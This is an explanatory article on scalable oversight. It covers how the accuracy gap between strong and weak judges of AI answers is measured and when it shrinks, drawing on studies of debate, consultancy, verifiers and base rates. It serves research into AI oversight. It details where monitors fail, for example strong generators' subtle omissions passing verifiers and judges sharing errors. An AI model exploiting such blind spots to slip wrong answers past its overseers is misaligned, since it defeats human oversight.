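# Which oversight tasks reveal a gap between strong and weak judges

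## What a gap between judges is and how it is measured

Developers of AI systems rely on judges, who may be people or other AI models, to decide whether a system's answer is right or which of several answers is better. The judge often knows less about the subject than the system does, which affects the verdict very little on some questions and a great deal on others. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public short pieces of chatbot advice on common complaints, some of it wrong. When shown wrong advice about recurring heartburn, 76.5% disagreed that it was accurate. When shown wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, only 41.7% disagreed, while 35.7% thought it was accurate and the rest were neutral. An expert should disagree in both cases, so the gap between novice and expert judges would be larger for the headache advice.

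In that survey the researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) had firmer labels, because four practising physicians rated the AI-written answers to 150 patients' questions. Of these answers, 44% were rated low in accuracy. Lay readers who did not know the source found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor replied that it would not, since the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain. The AI answer, that surgery might help but offered no guarantee, also sounds sensible to someone who has never heard of the condition.

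The judge gap is the strong judge's score minus the weak judge's score on the same questions, by a stated measure. The strong judge is the one who is more capable or better informed in the field, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the test, such as a medical qualification or results on other benchmarks. If we labeled judges by their scores on the test itself, the higher scorer would always be the strong judge, and the gap could never be negative.

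### Why the judge is often the weaker one

Much of the training of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) depends on verdicts of this kind. People, or a cheaper model, mark which answers are good, and the developer trains the model to give similar ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to keep supplying reliable labels, reward signals or critiques after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes why this is difficult: strong models write answers, plans, proofs and code that neither people nor weaker models can fully verify. A judge as strong as the model would usually be a similar model, open to the same doubts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, accordingly describe the usual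 arrangement as a powerful model that nobody yet has grounds to trust, overseen by a weaker judge that people trust.

If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can score a judge's verdict on it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed working for now on tasks where some people can tell. In this approach, which Cotra called sandwiching, the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another, and researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

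In the version that Bowman and colleagues set out, the non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill it needs. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text, and clinicians would read the results only afterwards.

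Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions, unaided participants averaged 57.2%, the model alone reached 65.6% at best, and participants with the model's help reached 75.4%. The published estimate for experts is 90%, so the gap between experts and participants was about 33 points without the model's help and about 15 with it. On QuALITY, a reading test in which participants had five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, the gaps were 45 and 17 points.

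Those figures depend heavily on who represents the non-experts and the experts. Each task began with five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group because that person did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. The person excluded from MMLU had scored 84%, and including them would have made the unaided average about 63% and the gap about 27 points. The 90% expert score is also uncertain, because it is a hypothesised score for a committee of specialists and no expert answered the MMLU questions in the experiment.

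Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that participants on MMLU were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that part of the gain came from participants answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This raises the pair's score without making anyone better at spotting wrong answers, and it will help less as models come to know everything the person knows.

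Later studies have changed who serves as the judge and the expert. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without the expertise to specify or check a piece of software works with a strong model on a document, and an expert evaluator who took no part in the work assesses how well it matches what the user wanted. The researchers measure success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used no human participants, replacing the human judge with weaker language models and the experts with labels from existing datasets.

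### Scoring one judge

All of these scores need a ground truth, the answer against which researchers mark the verdicts, such as an exam key or a panel's opinion. Shekar and colleagues counted an AI answer as highly accurate if none of their four physicians rejected it and no more than two said "maybe". Under a stricter rule, fewer answers would have counted as highly accurate.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It combines two abilities, and a judge can be strong in one and weak in the other. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a full set of figures for one LLM judge that assessed answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o to questions about statutes, with human raters' verdicts as the ground truth.

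| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The human raters passed 72.0% of the answers. The judge accepted 85.0% of those (61.2% of all answers), which is its true positive rate. It rejected 96.8% of the answers the raters failed (27.1% of all answers), which is its true negative rate. The judge is strict, and some of the answers it wrongly failed were factually sound but underspecified. Its accuracy is 88.3%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 90.9%.

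A judge that accepts every answer would be right 72.0% of the time, because that share of the answers was correct. This is only 16 points below the stronger judge's accuracy. But the judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. For the same two judges and the same answers, the gap in balanced accuracy is 41 points.

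### What the judge hears first

Experiments also differ in what the judge gets before deciding. In the baseline condition, the judge answers alone. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Kenton and colleagues ran their debates over three rounds. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The experimenters make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

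In standard consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot does not do. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have chosen, and open debate, in which one debater chooses a side and the other has to argue the opposite side. A judge who believes whatever the consultant says scores 50% in standard consultancy. In open consultancy, that judge's score equals the consultant's own accuracy, which in these experiments was 88%, 84% or 71% depending on the type of task. A high score in open consultancy may therefore show only that the judge defers to the consultant.

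Kenton and colleagues separate two reasons why a judge may be the weaker party. In some of their tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot, which is called information asymmetry. The same judge model can answer with and without the article, and the difference between its two scores is a gap caused only by missing information. In other tasks, everyone sees the same material, and the weaker judge lacks skill or background knowledge.

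In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges say which statement they believe and how confident they are, read the debate, and then answer again. The first answer serves as the baseline, which guards against crediting the debate with knowledge the judge already had.

### What a small gap can mean

If the test had enough questions, a large gap fairly clearly means that the strong judge caught things the weak judge missed. A small gap is ambiguous. Both judges may be right, both may be wrong, or the test may be too insensitive to show a difference. The scores below are invented and given as percentages, and half of the answers in each row are correct. TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates.

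| Reading | Answers judged | Strong judge: TPR / TNR (balanced) | Weak judge: TPR / TNR (balanced) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,000 | 96 / 94 (95) | 94 / 92 (93) | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) |
| Both wrong | 2,000 | 90 / 14 (52) | 92 / 8 (50) | 2 (0.1 to 3.9) |
| Test cannot tell | 50 | 80 / 72 (76) | 76 / 72 (74) | 2 (−15 to 19) |

The gap is 2 points every time. When both judges are right, the weak judge can do the work and the expert's time is better spent elsewhere. When both are wrong, the weak judge matches the expert only because the expert also waves nearly everything through, and hiring more experts would not help. With 50 answers, the true gap could be 15 points in the expert's favour, or the weak judge could be the better of the two. (The intervals treat the judges' errors as independent. Judges who mark the same answers tend to slip on the same ones,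 which narrows the interval somewhat, but not enough to rescue a test of 50.)

The level of the scores shows whether both judges are right or both are wrong, but only if the ground truth doesn't come from the strong judge. If the answer key is an expert's opinion, the expert scores 100% by construction, and when a weak judge makes the same mistake as the expert, both are counted as right.

Judges do share mistakes of this sort. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, checks two LLM judges against human raters. Each judge agrees with the humans well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.8, but the two share about two-thirds of their errors. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that the human raters had rejected, and 6.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This leniency appeared with the strongest models, where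 oversight has the most to catch. Each judge also rejected more than a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Neither judge is the designated expert, so these figures do not measure a judge gap, but they do mean that agreement between two judges is poor evidence that either is right.

### When better information makes a better judge

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell defined when one source of information is better than another, whatever the decision. He described a source by how likely each possible finding is in each possible state of the world. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can use it to attain any result they could attain with the other.

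A second, equivalent way of comparing sources is to call one better if a person could produce the other's findings by adding random noise to it, which statisticians call garbling. Half of the equivalence is easy to show, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. Somebody with the better source can always add the noise and then act as the worse-informed person would, so the better source never has to lead to a worse result. The other half is that if one source is at least as good for every decision, the other source must be a garbled version of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states of the world, and Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a proof that also covers more states and an unlimited number of possible findings. For right-or-wrong questions, which have two states, the comparison depends only on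 the two kinds of error, rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) states that the better of two sources does at least as well in every decision problem and strictly better in some. This is a weak guarantee, because the two can do equally well in the other problems. An example with two of QuantEcon's sources shows in which problems the better one has an advantage.

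Suppose that half of an AI system's answers are correct, and that each judge forms a favourable or an unfavourable impression of each answer. The strong judge's impression matches the truth 80% of the time and the weak judge's 60%. The strong judge puts the probability that an answer is correct at 0.8 after a favourable impression and 0.2 after an unfavourable one, while the weak judge puts it at 0.6 and 0.4. The strong judge could imitate the weak one exactly by reversing a random third of its impressions, so Blackwell's condition holds.

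Each judge must now accept or reject the answer. Accepting a correct answer gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses L points, and rejecting scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from accepting is p − (1 − p)L, so accepting is better than rejecting when p is above L/(1 + L).

| Loss L from accepting a wrong answer | Accept if p is above | Strong judge's average | Weak judge's average | Gap |
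|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 1, both judges follow their impressions, and the strong judge's are better. With a loss of 3, the weak judge is never sure enough to accept anything, while the strong judge still accepts after a favourable impression. With a loss of 9, both judges reject everything, because even the strong judge's 0.8 after a favourable impression is too low. Both accept everything when the loss is 0.1, since even 0.2 is then high enough. The strong judge knows more in all four rows, but with losses of 9 and 0.1 there is no gap, because nothing either judge could find would change the verdict. The gap is above zero only when the bar for acceptance lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

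Many pairs of judges cannot be ranked in this way. When judges answer only yes or no, Blackwell's 1951 condition requires the better judge's yes and no each to be at least as strong evidence as the other judge's. For example, a strict judge might accept 60% of correct answers and reject 95% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, an answer that the strict judge accepts is correct with probability 0.92, against 0.70 for the lenient judge. An answer that the lenient judge rejects is correct with probability 0.08, against 0.30 for the strict judge. Both have a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, so the measured gap is zero, but the strict judge is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, and the lenient judge is preferable if the reverse is true.

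The theorem is about ideal judges. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it for "any Bayesian decision maker", meaning one who revises probabilities correctly and then takes the best available action. Real judges sometimes behave as if they were ideal. Every judge model that Kenton and colleagues tested on the article-based tasks did best when it could read the article. But when Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI system's answers online, those people became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of one judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fell from about 85% before the debates to 79% after them, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An ideal judge could have ignored an unhelpful debate. A real expert can therefore score below a novice without contradicting Blackwell,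 and a gap of zero may mean that the expert's extra knowledge was irrelevant to the verdict, or that it was relevant and the expert misused it.

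## Difficulty of the question and strength of the answer

Strong and weak judges show a gap only on questions that the strong judge can usually answer and the weak judge usually cannot. Both judges answer easy questions correctly, and both fail on very hard ones.

### The item response curve

Exam designers describe this with the item response curve, which gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

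P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and that chance approaches 100% as ability rises above the difficulty and zero as it falls below. The constant *a* is the question's discrimination, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes as how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones.

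Suppose the strong judge has an ability of 1, the weak judge has an ability of −1, and a is 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Strong judge | Weak judge | Gap in points | Gap if judges can guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Middling | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 | 23 |
| Hard | 4 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 | 2 |

The last column accounts for guessing. A judge who knows nothing and has to choose between "right" and "wrong" will guess correctly half the time, so scores run from 50% to 100% instead of from zero, and every gap is half as large.

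The gap is largest when difficulty is halfway between the two judges' abilities. Making a question slightly harder lowers a judge's accuracy most when difficulty equals the judge's ability, because the curve is steepest there. Below the halfway point, the weak judge is nearer to that steep part, so its accuracy falls faster as difficulty rises and the gap grows. Above it, the strong judge's accuracy falls faster and the gap shrinks. Higher discrimination (a) makes the peak higher and narrower. With a = 3, the same two judges would differ by 91 points at difficulty 0 and by almost nothing at difficulty 4. With a = 0.3, they would differ by 15 points and 11 points.

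Whether a question is of middling difficulty therefore depends on the judges being compared. A question with a difficulty of 4 barely separates these two judges, but it would separate judges with abilities of 3 and 5 by 46 points.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests the idea by comparing a judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6 on 9,350 items from four benchmarks. The researchers rated each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other LLM judges got it wrong, so neither JEV's nor GPT-6's errors affected the rating. The gap between them appeared on items of middle difficulty. They scored nearly the same on ordinary preference questions, where the judge picks the better of two answers, but differed on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark about correctness.

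For two reward models (models that give answers a numerical score), the gap was instead smaller on the harder benchmark, JudgeBench. Skywork scored 94.0% and PairRM 65.5% on RewardBench, a gap of 28.5 points. On JudgeBench they scored 71.1% and 54.3%, a gap of 16.8 points. PairRM's JudgeBench score was close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it had little room to fall further.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fits a version of the curve to 17 small open models that graded students' answers to science questions. Each model had to choose one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory". The paper then sorts the answers into five equal groups by estimated difficulty. On a set of answers about basic electricity, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67.2% of the second-hardest group correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B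 graded close to 0% correctly. In the hardest group, OpenChat-3.5 fell to 12.9%, so it could lead any other model by at most 12.9 points.

Those scores are below the 20% that random choice among five labels would give. One reason is that the models tended to label difficult answers "partially correct" whatever the correct label was. Another is that Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same 17 models' errors, so the hardest group consists of answers that most of them mislabeled. Difficulty estimates from two separate halves of the graders correlated at 0.79, so the ordering is not just chance.

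The curve also assumes that one number describes a judge's ability and another describes a question's difficulty. OpenChat-3.5 had the highest ability of the 17 models on the electricity answers but only the eighth highest on a broader set of science answers. What is hard can differ even more between people and models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), human and AI judges tried to distinguish real photographs offered as legal evidence from AI-generated ones. Pictures of receipts and lists were the category where people did worst (60.8% accuracy) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best (90.0%).

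### Fifteen models as generators and judges

An oversight question has two parts, a problem and somebody's answer to it, but the curve treats them as one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately varied the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the generator that answers it, and the strength of the judge. They used 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 verbal reasoning problems from three other benchmarks. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, served both as generators and as judges, which the researchers call verifiers.

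Each model attempted each problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the average share of correct attempts across the models, so a low score means a hard problem. A model's solving ability is its own share of correct attempts. The verifiers then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. They saw no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

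Across all the problems Zhou and colleagues tested, better solvers were better verifiers, and the relation was nearly linear. It looked quite different when they split the problems by difficulty.

| Problems | Average share of attempts correct | How balanced accuracy changes as the verifier's solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 to 0.3 | Levels off at about 65% in mathematics, stays flat in the other two subjects |
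| Medium | 0.4 to 0.5 | Rises in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.8 to 0.9 | Rises steadily until the verifier solves about 90% of the problems, then steeply |

Results on the hard problems match what the item response curve predicts. On mathematics problems with a score between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both were about 70% accurate at verification.

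Easy problems fit this pattern less well. On the easiest mathematics problems, with scores above 0.9, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their verification accuracy still differed by about 10 points. On medium problems, where Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and another model about 50%, verification accuracy differed by only about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference on easy problems comes from something other than solving ability, such as whether a verifier notices a subtle mistake in another model's reasoning. An easy problem can therefore still make a difficult oversight question if the mistake in the answer is hard to see.

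*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the same general link between solving and verifying, though it varied with the type of task. For mathematics and logic puzzles, verifiers were more accurate than the difficulty of solving would suggest. A sudoku takes a long search to solve, but anybody can check a completed grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Checking the answer to a factual question, however, takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Two judges who differ greatly at solving sudokus may therefore differ little at checking them, whereas on factual questions the weaker judge's lack of knowledge also makes its verdicts less accurate.

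### Why judges reject correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues found that problem difficulty mainly affects the true positive rate. Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably as problems got easier, in every subject and model family. The true negative rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Their explanation is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one given. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterwards. Bob has six balls to choose from, two of which are the colour that Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, correctly counted two suitable balls out of six, but then gave the probability as 1/5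 and rejected the small model's answer.

The researchers had another model check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes GPT-4o made when solving the problem itself. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the explanations for rejecting correct answers to hard problems. These mistakes are therefore a major cause of false rejections, though they leave more than half of them unexplained.

Suppose a judge does nothing but solve the problem and accept answers that match its own. Let s be the probability that it solves the problem correctly. It accepts a correct answer only when its own is correct, so its true positive rate is s. If the answer can be any number, two wrong answers will rarely match, so its true negative rate is close to 1. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is then about (1 + s)/2, and the gap between two such judges is about half the difference between their values of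 s.

This formula gives Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B accuracies of about 80% and 70% for verifying answers to the hard mathematics problems. Both actually scored about 70%, so being better at solving the problems did not make Qwen3-32B better at verifying answers. On the medium problems, the formula gives 90% and 75%, but the real figures were about 75% and 70%. Verifiers evidently do not only compare results but also read the answer they are given, and they can accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

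On multiple-choice problems, this kind of judge can do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong answer whenever it matches the judge's own, which is half the time. The true positive rate is zero, the true negative rate is 50%, and balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, two wrong answers match about one time in nine, and balanced accuracy rises to 44%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard verbal reasoning problems, some of which have three options, but not on MMLU-Pro, which has ten, or in mathematics.

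One of those verbal problems states that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The correct answer in the key is "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with most of the generator's reasoning but rejected the answer because platypuses are not in fact reptiles. A judge who knew less zoology might have accepted it.

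### Why strong generators' mistakes get through

The strength of the generator mainly affects the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. Verifiers judged correct answers much more reliably. Most accepted more than 70% of the correct answers from every generator, and nearly all of those from the strongest generators.

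Strong generators fail on different problems from weak ones, which could have explained the decline. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They attribute the decline to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop before giving an answer, and a reader can notice all of these without solving the problem.

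Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but a few lines later it counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case near the start and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent and the mistake is an omission. When a model checked the wrong answers for surface errors, it found steadily fewer as the generators got stronger.

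Similarity between generator and judge may also contribute. Lu and colleagues found that the more a model's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more likely the verifier was to accept wrong ones, and that strong verifiers were especially prone to accept wrong answers from their own model family. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba, so resemblance could explain some of the fall from 68% to 17%, but not the whole pattern, since verifiers from other companies showed the decline too.

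A strong generator affects the gap between strong and weak judges in much the same way as a hard problem, because both judges start to fail. In an extreme case from the image study, which used newer models, four AI judges caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini 3 Pro Image. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 14.0% and the worst, Qwen3-VL-235B, caught 1.0%, a gap of 13 points even though both missed most of the fakes. Average detection was above 50% for only two image generators.

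### When GPT-4o does no better than a small model

Zhou and colleagues also asked how much a strong verifier helps in practice. A developer can have a model write many answers to a problem and keep only those a verifier accepts. The verification gain is the share of correct answers among those kept, minus the share among all answers. The researchers compared the gains from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

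GPT-4o's advantage over the small model shrank when the problem was very easy or very hard for the generator, and when the generator was strong. In either case, a developer could switch to the small model and lose very little.

However, neither verifier helped much there. On easy and hard problems the gain was at most 10 points with either model, and with a strong generator it never exceeded about 10 points. On verbal reasoning problems answered by the strongest generator, both verifiers accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy only because it also accepted more of the correct answers.

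The gap closes on both the hardest and the easiest problems, but for different reasons. On the hardest, both models are poor judges. On the easiest, most answers are correct and both models accept them, so a verifier can improve little. If 95% of the answers are already correct, even a perfect verifier can add only 5 points. The small gap on easy problems reflects this limit and doesn't prove that both judges are good. In balanced accuracy, the two verifiers were closest on the hard problems and further apart on the easy ones. A developer who cares about the average answer can therefore use the small model on easy problems, but one who needs to catch rare mistakes should check the true negative rates first.

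Verification helped most in the opposite case, when a strong verifier checked a weak generator's answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points lower than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

### A model with two plateaus

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe floors and ceilings in another way. They treat oversight as a contest and give each model an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, for how well it does the overseer's job. If an overseer has rating E and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

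P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − E)/400))

This is the item response curve again, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and a discrimination of about 0.0058. Their own contribution is a formula for how the overseer's rating depends on its general ability g:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model cannot do the task at all, and a little more general ability makes no difference, just as a slightly brighter toddler would still lose every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task. Above g₂, more general ability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

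Two judges on the same plateau have no gap, however much their general ability differs. On the slope, their task ratings differ by α times the difference in their general ability. Suppose two judges on the slope are 200 points apart in general ability and face an opponent whose task rating is halfway between theirs. If α is 1, they win 64% and 36% of the time, a gap of 28 percentage points. If α is 0.25, the gap is 7 percentage points. A small gap can therefore also occur on the slope, if general ability has little effect on performance at the task.

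Engels and colleagues tested the formula by having models write programs to play a toy game. Two players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always say 21 on their next turn, so 16 is a winning number, as are 11, 6 and 1. Once a model has found this strategy, greater capability doesn't help. The ratings showed a floor, a slope and a ceiling, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

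They then ran debates between 13 models, which also took turns as the judge. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The debates followed Kenton and colleagues' format, and the judge could not see the source article.

| Dataset | Type of question | Judge's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Rises |
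| QuALITY | Long stories | Rises |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems | Rises |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about short passages | Mostly flat |

On the first three datasets, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. On BoolQ, general ability helped little in either role. The flat line for judges on BoolQ could mean that they all scored near the floor, that they all scored near the ceiling, or that α is small for this kind of question.

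The result could also be an accident of the sample, because each dataset had only 20 questions. A judge with a true success rate of 70% would quite often get between 12 and 16 of 20 questions right. Running the same questions with more pairs of debaters reduces some of the randomness but doesn't show how the judges would do on other BoolQ questions.

### Results with newer models

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as their strong verifier, and Engels and colleagues ran their experiments between February and April 2025 with models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. The levels at which these judges reached a floor or ceiling no longer apply to the best models.

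Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of their study with stronger models. With Qwen3-235B, the effects of difficulty and generator strength were the same. Two models that reason at length before answering were also worse at catching mistakes by strong generators than by weak ones, but unlike the other verifiers, they caught more mistakes as the problems got easier.

Proof checking shows how the middle of the difficulty range has moved. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to tell correct proofs from broken ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.95, so the task hardly separates them. The older Claude Opus 4 scored 0.74. When the models also had to give a structured explanation of why a proof was correct, Opus 4.5 fell to 0.74 and Opus 4 to 0.36. The gap between the two Claude models widened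 from 25 to 38 points because Opus 4.5 no longer scored near the maximum on the harder task.

Strong and weak judges still differ on harder proofs, mainly in how many flawed proofs they accept. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the smaller open models tended to accept flawed proofs more often. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs, while the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, compared with 17 for the smaller model. Their total error counts, 207 and 268, make the two models look much more alike than they are.

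Over-strict marking caused 98.9% of GPT-5.5's false rejections, whereas GPT-4o's often came from failing to solve the problem. A stronger judge can therefore lose part of its lead by holding answers to a higher standard than the answer key's.

A hard test can still separate judges when some of them score close to chance. *RubricEval* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can tell if an answer meets a particular requirement. On its easy questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored around 90% and GPT-4o scored 84%. On its hard questions, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of about 56%, barely better than guessing, while gpt-oss-120b lost only 13.7 points and stayed near 76%. The gap between them therefore grew from about 6 points to about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored about 56% on the hard questions, so comparing only it with GPT-4o would have suggested that the questions were too hard.

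Judges can also reach similar scores well above chance. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests six judges on whether AI agents have used software tools correctly. All six got worse as the tasks got harder, for each of the five generators that did the work. On the hard tasks, without a reference answer, their scores fell between 77% and 82% for four of the five generators. The paper attributes this to a limit in the task rather than in the judges. Faulty test material is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since validators unanimously approved 93.9% of the hard versions. Scores near 80% do not show whether the six judges fail on the same cases. If they do, replacing one judge with another will not help, but if they don't, a second judge would catch some of the first one's errors.

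## Base rates and predictable outcomes

When nearly all of a system's answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything. A strong and a weak judge may then have almost the same accuracy, although the strong one catches many more mistakes.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are correct. Both judges accept 90% of the correct answers. The strong judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones and the weak judge 50%.

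| | Strong judge | Weak judge | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 950 | 855 | 855 | 950 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy if only 500 answers were correct | 85.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% |

The judges are equally good at their work in both cases, but the gap is 1.5 points in one and 15 in the other. If b is the base rate of correct answers, then

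gap in accuracy = b × (difference in true positive rates) + (1 − b) × (difference in true negative rates)

The true negative rates differ by 30 points, but at a base rate of 95% this changes accuracy by only 1.5 points. A difference in the true positive rate changes accuracy by almost the same amount. If the strong judge accepted 88% of correct answers instead of 90%, it would lose 19 correct verdicts per 1,000 answers, more than the 15 it gains by catching extra mistakes, and its accuracy would fall below the weak judge's.

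A gap of 1.5 points is also hard to detect. With 1,000 answers and independent errors, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 4 points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could not tell which judge was better.

### When a valid test loses to the base rate

The strong judge rejects 135 answers, but only 40 of them (30%) are wrong. The weak judge rejects 120, of which 25 (21%) are wrong. An answer that either judge rejects is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who wants as few errors as possible should ignore both judges and accept every answer. Doing so produces 50 errors, compared with 105 from following the strong judge and 120 from following the weak one.

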